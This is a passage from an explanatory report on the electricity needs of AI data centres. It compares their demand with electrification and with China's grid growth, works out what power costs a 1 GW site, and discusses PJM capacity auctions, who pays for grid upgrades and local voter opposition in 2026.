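- Electricity a similar electric car needs, at 80% efficiency: 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 kWh.

The electric car uses just under a third as much energy as the petrol car, which agrees with the figure in Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The saving is smaller if a power plant burns fuel to charge the car. A gas plant with 50% efficiency would burn 40 kWh of gas, and a typical coal plant would burn about 60 kWh of coal, almost as much energy as the petrol contained.

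A heat pump saves energy by using electricity to move heat into a building from the air or ground outside. It typically delivers about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. A house that needs 12,000 kWh of heat a year would burn about 13,300 kWh of gas in a boiler with 90% efficiency, but a heat pump would use only 4,000 kWh of electricity. Even if a gas plant generated all of that electricity, it would burn 8,000 kWh of gas, 40% less than the boiler.

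Electrification therefore reduces an economy's total energy needs but increases its need for electricity. The electric car above would use 3,000 kWh a year if driven 15,000 kilometres. A 1 GW data centre at full power uses as much electricity as 2.9 million such cars. Drivers bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. At 3,000 kWh each, these would add about 60 TWh a year, close to the 70 TWh increase in data centres' use in 2025. The real figure is lower because many of these cars are plug-in hybrids that also burn petrol.

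Electric cars can charge at night, when many power plants have spare capacity, but heat pumps need the most power on cold mornings. PJM expects its winter peak at that time, so heat pumps compete directly with data centres for firm capacity.

### Why the world's energy is not a reserve for AI

A very large oil tanker carries about two million barrels of crude oil. The world uses that much in less than half an hour, at the 103 million barrels a day that Ember gives for 2025. A power plant with 35% efficiency would generate about 1.2 TWh from the whole cargo, enough to run a 1 GW data centre for seven weeks.

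However, a developer who owned the tanker would still need a gigawatt of oil-fired generators to run the data centre, tanks to hold the fuel, a permit to burn it, and transformers and cables to carry the electricity. That equipment takes years to obtain.

Electric cars need new generation, so replacing petrol cars with them can reduce the world's total energy use while increasing competition for grid capacity. The petrol saved does not become electricity that AI can use. Comparing AI's demand with the 600 EJ of world energy use therefore gives good evidence that AI will not exhaust the world's fuel, but it does not help determine whether a data centre in Ohio can open in 2028.

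### Competition for equipment and workers

The IEA expects world electricity demand to grow by about 1,100 TWh a year to 2030, compared with 700 TWh a year over the past decade. Data centres account for only a small part of this, as the yearly averages show:

| Forecast growth, 2025–2030 | TWh added per year |
|---|---|
| World, all uses | about 1,100 |
| China, all uses | 520 |
| India, all uses | 114 |
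| United States, all uses | 84 |
| European Union, all uses | 60 |
| World's data centres | 92 |
| World's AI-focused data centres | 62 |

India alone is expected to add more electricity demand than all the world's data centres. If data centres grew twice as fast as forecast, world supply would have to grow by about 1,190 TWh a year instead of 1,100, or 8% more. In the United States, where data centres account for about half of the forecast growth in demand, doubling their growth would raise total growth by about 50%. The rest of the growth in American demand comes largely from air conditioning, heat pumps, electric cars and new factories for chips and batteries.

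All of these users need grid equipment and people to install it, and transformers already take years to arrive. The IEA says that more than 2,500 GW of projects, including power plants, batteries and large users, are stalled in connection queues worldwide, and that yearly investment in grids must rise by 50% by 2030. In the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, the consulting firm Kearney warns that grids and storage are not growing as fast as generation.

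A street of car chargers may need a small transformer on a pole, while a large data centre needs several that weigh many tonnes. The two still compete, because manufacturers make both kinds of transformer from copper and a special grade of steel, and the same utilities have to plan and connect both.

AI companies will often win this competition, because a delay costs them far more than the equipment does. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to the IEA. A bus company that needs transformers to charge its fleet cannot match that spending, so a shortage could slow electrification more than it slows AI.

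### Will a larger industry arrive in time?

Electrification has already made batteries cheaper. Carmakers' orders paid for many of the factories and improvements that brought prices down, and AI companies now buy batteries to smooth their load or store solar power. Ember reports that the world's battery capacity grew by 66% in 2025, and the IEA expects solar generation alone to grow by more than 600 TWh a year until 2030. Electrification has probably made panels and batteries easier for AI companies to get, although American import tariffs can cancel out some of the price cuts.

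However, even the large gas turbines that the expanded factories ship in 2030 will start running only in about 2032. Transformers may also stay scarce for years. A new transformer factory might take two years to open, and its first transformers another year to make and install (both invented figures). If a company decided to build one now, those transformers would enter service around the end of 2029. American electricians usually train for four or five years, so an apprentice who starts now will qualify in about 2031.

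Until about 2030, electrification probably makes transformers, large turbines and skilled workers harder for AI companies to get. In the 2030s, a larger equipment industry should help them more, provided that manufacturers expand now. Electrification gives manufacturers a better reason to expand than AI alone, since an AI bust could leave new factories idle. A transformer factory is a safer investment if cars, heat pumps, air conditioners and the rest of the economy together add about 1,000 TWh of demand a year.

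### China's growth

China's power industry meets about as much new electricity demand each year as all the world's data centres used in 2025, which was 485 TWh. Chinese demand passed 9,500 TWh in 2025, after growing by an average of 450 TWh a year over the previous decade, and the IEA expects it to grow by 520 TWh a year to 2030.

China's electricity demand grew by about 460 TWh in 2025. Its solar panels generated roughly 330 TWh more than the year before, enough to cover about 70% of the increase. The IEA reports that strong growth in renewables reduced coal use in Chinese power plants.

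China's electricity consumption has grown more slowly in 2026. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecast growth of 5.5% for the year, but *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), a release by China's National Energy Administration (国家能源局), reports a rise of only 3.7% from January to October, to 8,944 TWh. The official total includes somewhat more consumption than the IEA's. At 5.5%, China would have used about 155 TWh more in those ten months, more than twice the 2025 growth in electricity use by the world's data centres. An error in the forecast for Chinese factories and air conditioners can therefore change the projected world total by more than AI does.

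The same release shows where the growth came from:

| January–October 2026 | Electricity used | Growth | Share of China's total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle charging and battery swapping | 150 TWh | 55.9% | 17% |
| Internet data services | 89 TWh | 40.8% | 8% |
| All uses | 8,944 TWh | 3.7% | 100% |

A single month can give a very different impression. People's Daily Online's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) reports that electricity use by data services grew by 34.7% in October. *10月居民生活用电量同比下降6.4%* (周, 2026) reports that data services accounted for 18.9% of that month's increase in demand and vehicle charging for 51.2%. These shares were high because total demand grew by only 1.6%. An official at the China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, attributed the slow growth mainly to cooler weather than in the previous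 October and to falling demand from energy-intensive industries.

"Internet data services" is also a narrower category than the IEA's "data centres". The official figures imply that these services used about 76 TWh in 2025, compared with the IEA's 117 TWh for Chinese data centres. The difference probably comes from computing that banks, manufacturers and other companies run for themselves.

### Could the United States build as fast?

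China plans its power system ahead of demand. *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) cites David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, who says the state directs money to power projects before customers need them and accepts that some will fail. He says American investors usually want their money back in three to five years, while a power project can take a decade to build and pay off. He adds that China treats data centres as a convenient way to "soak up oversupply".

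Fishman says that China's reserve margin has never fallen below 80% to 100%, while American grids typically keep about 15%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. If his Chinese figure counts the rated capacity of every plant, including solar farms that produce nothing at night, the equivalent American figure is about 69%, because the United States had 1,281 GW of capacity and a record peak demand of 759 GW in 2025. China may still have more spare firm capacity, but these percentages are not good evidence of how much more.

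Coal is a large part of China's advantage. Fishman says that if AI demand grew faster than new renewable projects, China could run idle coal plants until it had built more renewables, which he calls "not preferable" but "doable". The United States has closed many of its coal plants. China's approach causes pollution, and customers or the state must pay for the coal plants even when they are idle.

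The other major difference is access to chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Despite China's plentiful electricity, its data centres added much less demand in 2025 than those in the United States, and accounted for only about 3% of the total growth in China's electricity demand. China's grid has therefore not yet had to absorb an AI boom as large, relative to other growth in demand, as the one in the United States.

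China's record is strong evidence that power plants and lines can be built on the scale AI needs. It is weaker evidence about what American companies can do by 2028, because they cannot copy decades of planning in two years. If American electricity demand and supply grew by 5% in a year, as China's did in 2025, the United States would add about 200 TWh, as much as its data centres are expected to add in five years.

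### American growth before and after 1973

Electricity use in the United States once grew faster than that. It rose from about 290 TWh in 1950 to about 1,390 TWh in 1970, or roughly 8% a year, as families bought refrigerators, televisions and air conditioners and industry expanded.

American electricity demand grew by an average of only around 0.3% a year from about 2005 to 2023. The IEA attributes the stagnation in rich countries to more efficient equipment and changes in industry. American demand grew by 2% in 2025, more than three times its average rate over the previous decade, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

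Growth of 2% a year is low by the standards of the 1960s, but total demand is now much larger, so the forecast increase of 84 TWh a year exceeds the average of about 70 TWh a year that the United States added in that decade. The American economy was then about a fifth of its present size, so adding that much electricity took a far larger share of its money and workers than it would today.

Power plants and lines were also easier to build in some ways. Most utilities were monopolies that planned both together and could recover the cost from their customers. Each generation of plants was larger and cheaper to run than the last. The main federal laws on environmental review and air pollution date from 1970 or later. Demand was spread over millions of homes and thousands of factories, so a utility's forecast did not depend on whether one customer would build a gigawatt site.

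Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, while utilities were still building plants for the earlier growth rate. They cancelled dozens of nuclear reactors, some of them half-built. A Washington State agency that had planned five reactors finished only one, and it defaulted on its debt in 1983.

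## What power costs AI companies and other customers

Electricity is a small part of what an AI data centre costs, so AI companies can pay far more for power than most other customers. Their spending can get a site running sooner, but it can also raise other people's bills, and many towns now refuse data centres.

### A year's costs at a 1 GW site

Electricity for a site that draws 1 GW all year costs about $440 million at $50 per megawatt-hour and about $880 million at $100.

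Epoch AI has modelled the other costs for a typical American data centre that a large cloud company owns and fills with Nvidia GB200 systems. The model spreads the price of the chips and buildings over their expected lives, including the cost of capital, then adds power, maintenance, staff, land and taxes. The total is $8.5 billion a year for each gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and an average load of 71%, which implies an electricity bill of about 7% of the total:

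1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh = $590 million

Everything except electricity therefore costs about $7.9 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $6.9 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The table adds the cost of electricity for a site that runs at full power all year.

| Price per MWh | Electricity per year | Total cost per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.44 billion | $7.4 billion | 6% |
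| $100 | $0.88 billion | $7.8 billion | 11% |
| $305 (solar and batteries in West Texas) | $2.7 billion | $9.6 billion | 28% |

Doubling the electricity price from $50 to $100 raises the total cost by only 6%. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the investment firm Bernstein estimates a higher electricity bill of $1.3 billion a year because it assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. It still describes operating costs as modest compared with the cost of building the site.

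How soon the chips go out of date affects a company's costs much more than the price of power does. If the chips last three years, Epoch AI's estimate of the total cost rises to about $13 billion a year, and if they last seven, it falls to $7 billion.

Waiting for power is also expensive. If finished buildings and chips go without power for a year, the company loses a year's use of equipment that costs $6.9 billion a year. At the rental prices that Newkirk and colleagues used, it loses about $16 billion of income. Paying $100 instead of $50 per megawatt-hour adds $440 million a year, so a company that opened a year earlier could pay the higher price for 16 to 36 years before the extra cost outweighed the gain.

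### Is an off-grid plant worth $5 billion?

Holbrook and colleagues make a more extreme case for paying for speed. They estimate that an off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. They also estimate that a gigawatt can earn up to $100 billion a year when an AI company sells access to its models, with more than 90% left after direct costs. At that rate, revenue would cover the plant's cost in about 20 days. They therefore call it a "no-brainer" to pay twice as much for a plant, or accept 30% lower efficiency, to open sooner.

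The $100 billion is SemiAnalysis's estimate and reflects prices and demand in 2026. It cannot be an industry average. If each of the 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025 earned that much, revenue would be $3 trillion a year, about four times what the leading cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. Much of the capacity goes to training, experiments and free chatbots, which bring in little or no money directly.

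Suppose a gigawatt earns a tenth as much, $10 billion a year. The plant then costs six months of revenue instead of 20 days, and the company still has to pay for its chips. The table shows the gain from opening two years early, assuming the plant costs $5 billion, uses $0.2 billion of gas a year and is worthless once the grid connection arrives.

| Revenue per GW | Gain if the company already has its chips | Gain if it could have bought them two years later |
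|---|---|---|
| $100 billion a year | $195 billion | $179 billion |
| $10 billion a year | $15 billion | −$1 billion |

At the lower revenue, the plant is still a good investment for a company with idle chips. A company that could have postponed the whole project would lose about $1 billion, but could probably recover that by selling the generators or keeping them as backup.

A permanent plant is much easier to justify than one the site needs for only a year or two. Spread over 20 years at 7% interest, the plant's $5 billion cost comes to about $0.47 billion a year. Adding the cost of gas brings the total to about $0.7 billion a year, not much more than the $0.6 billion for grid power in Epoch AI's model. The case for on-site power therefore doesn't depend on revenue of $100 billion.

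### What money can and cannot speed up

A company that can afford to pay double can buy fuel cells or less efficient engines, or outbid a utility for a turbine factory's production slots. Some suppliers will lease generators and deliver compressed gas by lorry until a pipeline opens. Large down payments also help manufacturers expand, as they have at GE Vernova.

However, outbidding a utility for a turbine only changes who gets it, and expanding turbine factories takes years. Holbrook and colleagues also report that labour shortages are getting worse.

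Permits and pipelines are even harder to speed up. The Clean Air Act gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major source of pollution, and the applicant usually has to supply a year of air-monitoring data. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle for the Shackelford County site and Project Jupiter are together worth more than $150 billion, but Jupiter does not yet have its permit or its gas.

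The developer of a power plant may also have far less money than the AI company it serves. Lenders want a long-term contract with a customer before they fund a plant, and the customer wants a credible opening date before it signs. The developer can't offer one until it has paid deposits on the equipment. xAI avoided this problem by building its own plant. Other AI companies buy power under long contracts from specialists such as VoltaGrid, which supply and run the generators.

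### How a capacity auction sets prices

AI companies' demand affects other customers most visibly through PJM's capacity auctions. Before each auction, PJM draws up a demand curve, which sets how much it will pay for each level of capacity. It then accepts offers from the cheapest upwards. Modo Energy's *PJM's 2028/29 capacity auction* explains that the price is set where supply meets this curve. Every accepted plant receives that price, even if its owner would have taken less, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

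A small increase in demand can therefore raise the price of all capacity. Suppose PJM needs 99 GW and owners offer exactly that much for $30 per megawatt per day or less. The bill is about $1.1 billion a year. If PJM needs one more gigawatt and its owner wants $300, the owners of all 100 GW receive $300 and the bill rises to about $11 billion.

Similarly, PJM's bill rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in the auction for 2025/26. The prices below are from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026).

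| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

A kilowatt of capacity cost about $11 a year at the 2024 price and costs $119 at the 2028 price. A household that needs 3 kilowatts at the peak (an illustrative figure) would pay about $360 a year instead of $30 if its utility bought all its capacity at auction. Many households will pay less because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts (PJM, 2026).

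The last three prices would have been higher without a cap that PJM agreed with state governors and federal regulators. New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* reports that the July 2026 price would have reached $554.72 without the cap. The bill would have been about $28 billion, nearly $12 billion more than with the cap, for almost no extra capacity.

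That is a good argument for a short-run cap, since the delivery year was less than two years away and owners had little time to build anything. It is a weaker argument for a lasting cap, because investors in new plants care about prices over decades. The New Jersey investigation found that uncertain data-centre demand and possible changes to PJM's rules were already making investment unappealing. Julia Hoos of the consulting firm Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). The cap also covers PJM's next auction, scheduled for December 2026.

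### How much of the increase comes from data centres?

Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, attributes $29.4 billion (46%) of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four capacity auctions to data centres. They accounted for $6.3 billion (38%) of the cost of the latest auction, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). These amounts are how much data centres' demand raised costs for all customers, including the data centres themselves.

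Most of the increase comes from forecast demand. Utility Dive reported that in the auction for 2027/28, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres, including $6.2 billion for sites that did not yet exist. If some of those sites never open, their forecast demand will still have raised the prices customers paid.

Other analysts blame PJM itself. In *Full of Cold Air*, a SemiAnalysis report, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and they consider the auction's design the main reason bills in the region have risen by about 20%. Works in Progress blames the connection queue, and reports that the $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in the queue had been connected.

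These explanations can all be right. The monitor's figures imply that data centres accounted for about 54% of the cost of the auctions for 2025/26 and 2026/27, and 54% and 63% add up to more than 100%. When supply is tight, either removing some demand or adding some supply would lower the price for everyone, so the same dollars can appear in several estimates. The monitor's 46% is good evidence that bills would have been much lower without data centres, but it doesn't rule out large savings from better rules.

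### When new demand raises or lowers prices

Data centres can also make electricity cheaper. Spencer and Singh explain that building power plants and networks usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the cost of an electricity system. If a grid has spare capacity, a new customer shares those costs and uses equipment that would otherwise be idle. If the grid has little spare capacity, it has to run expensive plants and build new ones to supply the customer.

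Consider an invented grid that sells 100 TWh a year, with $5 billion of fixed costs and $5 billion of fuel costs. Its electricity costs $100 per megawatt-hour. New data centres then use another 10 TWh, which takes $0.5 billion of fuel:

- With no new equipment, the average cost falls to $95 ($10.5 billion ÷ 110 TWh).
- With new plants and lines that cost $1.5 billion a year, it rises to $109 ($12 billion ÷ 110 TWh).

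The average stays at $100 if the new equipment costs $0.5 billion a year. Data centres' steady demand helps by making good use of equipment. The IEA puts the average load of a typical data centre at 75% to 90% of its peak. But a site that reserves a larger connection than it needs can leave a utility with half-used lines for years.

Between 2019 and 2024, American states with faster growth in electricity demand generally did not have larger price increases, according to the IEA. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, also rejects the claim that data centres inevitably raise household bills. The evidence supports rejecting that claim, but the IEA's comparison does not control for fuel prices or taxes, and a state average can hide a large local increase.

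In Texas, for example, traders in March 2026 were paying about the same for electricity to be delivered in each year up to 2030, which suggests that they expected supply to keep pace with demand. But data centres may already have raised the prices that traders expected to stay stable. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated, as Arshad reports, that data centres had raised wholesale prices in 2025 by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth and by nearly 20% in the southern part of California's Bay Area.

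Wholesale prices account for about 30% to 50% of a household's bill. If a utility passed on the whole 17%, the bill would rise by about 5% to 8%. The same study found that the cost falls most heavily on poorer and rural households.

### Who pays for new plants and lines?

Feng and You also found that data centres paid 38% of the infrastructure costs of their growth in 2025, or $3.12 billion out of $8.25 billion across four American grids. The remaining $5.1 billion is less than 1% of what the leading cloud companies planned to invest in 2026, so the industry could afford to pay it. Whether it does depends on how regulators divide the costs.

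Some grids charge a new user only for the wires that link it to the network, while others also charge for the upgrades it makes necessary elsewhere. The rest goes into the rates that all customers pay. In most countries, data centres pay the same rates as other large users, but several places are changing this:

- Virginia will have a separate class from January 2027 for users above 25 megawatts with steady demand. They will have to pay a minimum charge even if they use less power than they reserved, make a long-term commitment and pay a fee if they leave.
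- Hydro-Québec, the main utility in Quebec, has proposed charging data centres above 5 megawatts about twice what large customers pay now.
- Some American states require data centres to bring their own power.

Other customers can still face higher costs when an AI company arranges its own power. Buying an existing plant's output adds no supply. If the company builds a new plant and takes less power from the grid, other customers may have to pay more of the cost of the wires.

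On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies made a voluntary pledge at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centres. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, says the companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, because data centres and households buy capacity in the same auction and pay the same price. He wants data centres to arrange their own generation, or else buy capacity in a separate auction with 15-year contracts. The companies would then bear the risk of their inflated forecasts.

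Federal regulators have not settled who should pay. In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order to PJM did not say who should pay for network upgrades, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. In September, FERC approved only part of PJM's plan for an emergency capacity purchase, largely because of concerns about how it would divide the cost. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, PJM had planned to start taking offers on 30 September. It now intends to hold the purchase in March 2027, so the dispute over cost has delayed new supply by about half a year.

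In *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), the US Department of Energy urges the grid operator PJM to make large new users, such as data centres, pay for the generation and infrastructure they need. According to Howland, some grid operators proposed rules in November under which large users would bring their own capacity.

### Local refusal

A community can refuse a data centre even if the company would pay every cost it causes. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures that would restrict construction in different ways, and all but one went against data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

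Electricity bills were one reason voters opposed data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over pollution. Better rules on who pays could satisfy people who worry about their bills, but would not give a town cleaner air or more say over its land.

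The votes probably overstate national opposition, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. But a University of Pennsylvania survey in the summer of 2026 found that 61% of American adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area.

AI companies could offer to pay local residents to accept a data centre. One per cent of the yearly cost of a site with 1 GW of computing is $85 million, enough to give $8,500 a year to each of 10,000 households. Some towns might accept such an offer, but others would still refuse. A developer who loses a vote after two years of planning has to start again elsewhere, perhaps where the wait for power is longer. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July that growing opposition could make data-centre projects riskier for lenders, so refusals in some towns may raise borrowing costs for projects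 in others.

Governments have also paused construction for technical reasons. Singapore temporarily stopped new connections because its grid was constrained, and the IEA considers such pauses reasonable where power is scarce. These pauses can end when new capacity opens. But more power plants will not change the minds of voters who object to the data centre itself, and those voters may oppose the plants too.

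Texas matters most, because developers plan more on-site power there than in any other state. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won the US Senate race there, wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost $3.3 billion. The state legislature would have to make that change. Its next regular session begins in January 2027, when Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect who campaigned for a pause, takes office.
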